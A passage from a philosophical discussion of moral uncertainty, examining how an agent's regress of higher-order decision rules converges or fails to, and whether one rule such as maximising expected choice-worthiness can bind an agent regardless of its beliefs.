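The scores converge here because each rule gives a result strictly between the worst and best scores that the agent thinks possible. A rule that always adopts the worst score does not meet this condition. If the agent gives that rule just 1 per cent credence in every round, and gives the rest to averaging, the score for closing falls by 1 per cent each round and approaches 0, so a rule that the agent almost certainly rejects determines the result. If the agent also gives some credence to a rule that always adopts the best score, the possible scores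 for closing will range from 0 to 10 in every round.

The method also needs a common scale for the scores in every round. An agent that rescales them each time may favour one option after odd rounds and the other after even rounds, and never settle. The agent might also reasonably doubt that it should have the same credences in every round, or have any credences at all about its hundredth-order uncertainty.

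Another response stops the regress by holding that one rule applies to an agent whatever it believes about that rule. For example, the agent might always have to maximise the expected score given its credences in different moral theories. If it doubted this rule, it would be making a mistake, and it should still follow the rule. The obvious objection is that this imposes a standard the agent may sincerely reject after careful thought. Defenders reply that any theory of how to act, including one that tells everyone to follow their own beliefs, imposes a standard on people who disagree with it.

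The reply is fair, but it doesn't establish which rule should have this status, and someone who prefers the cautious rule could defend that rule in the same way. An agent that writes its own program still has to choose a rule, because a program that keeps consulting higher rules without limit never acts. The agent can allow its successor to revise the rule, but the successor will need some procedure for deciding whether to do so.
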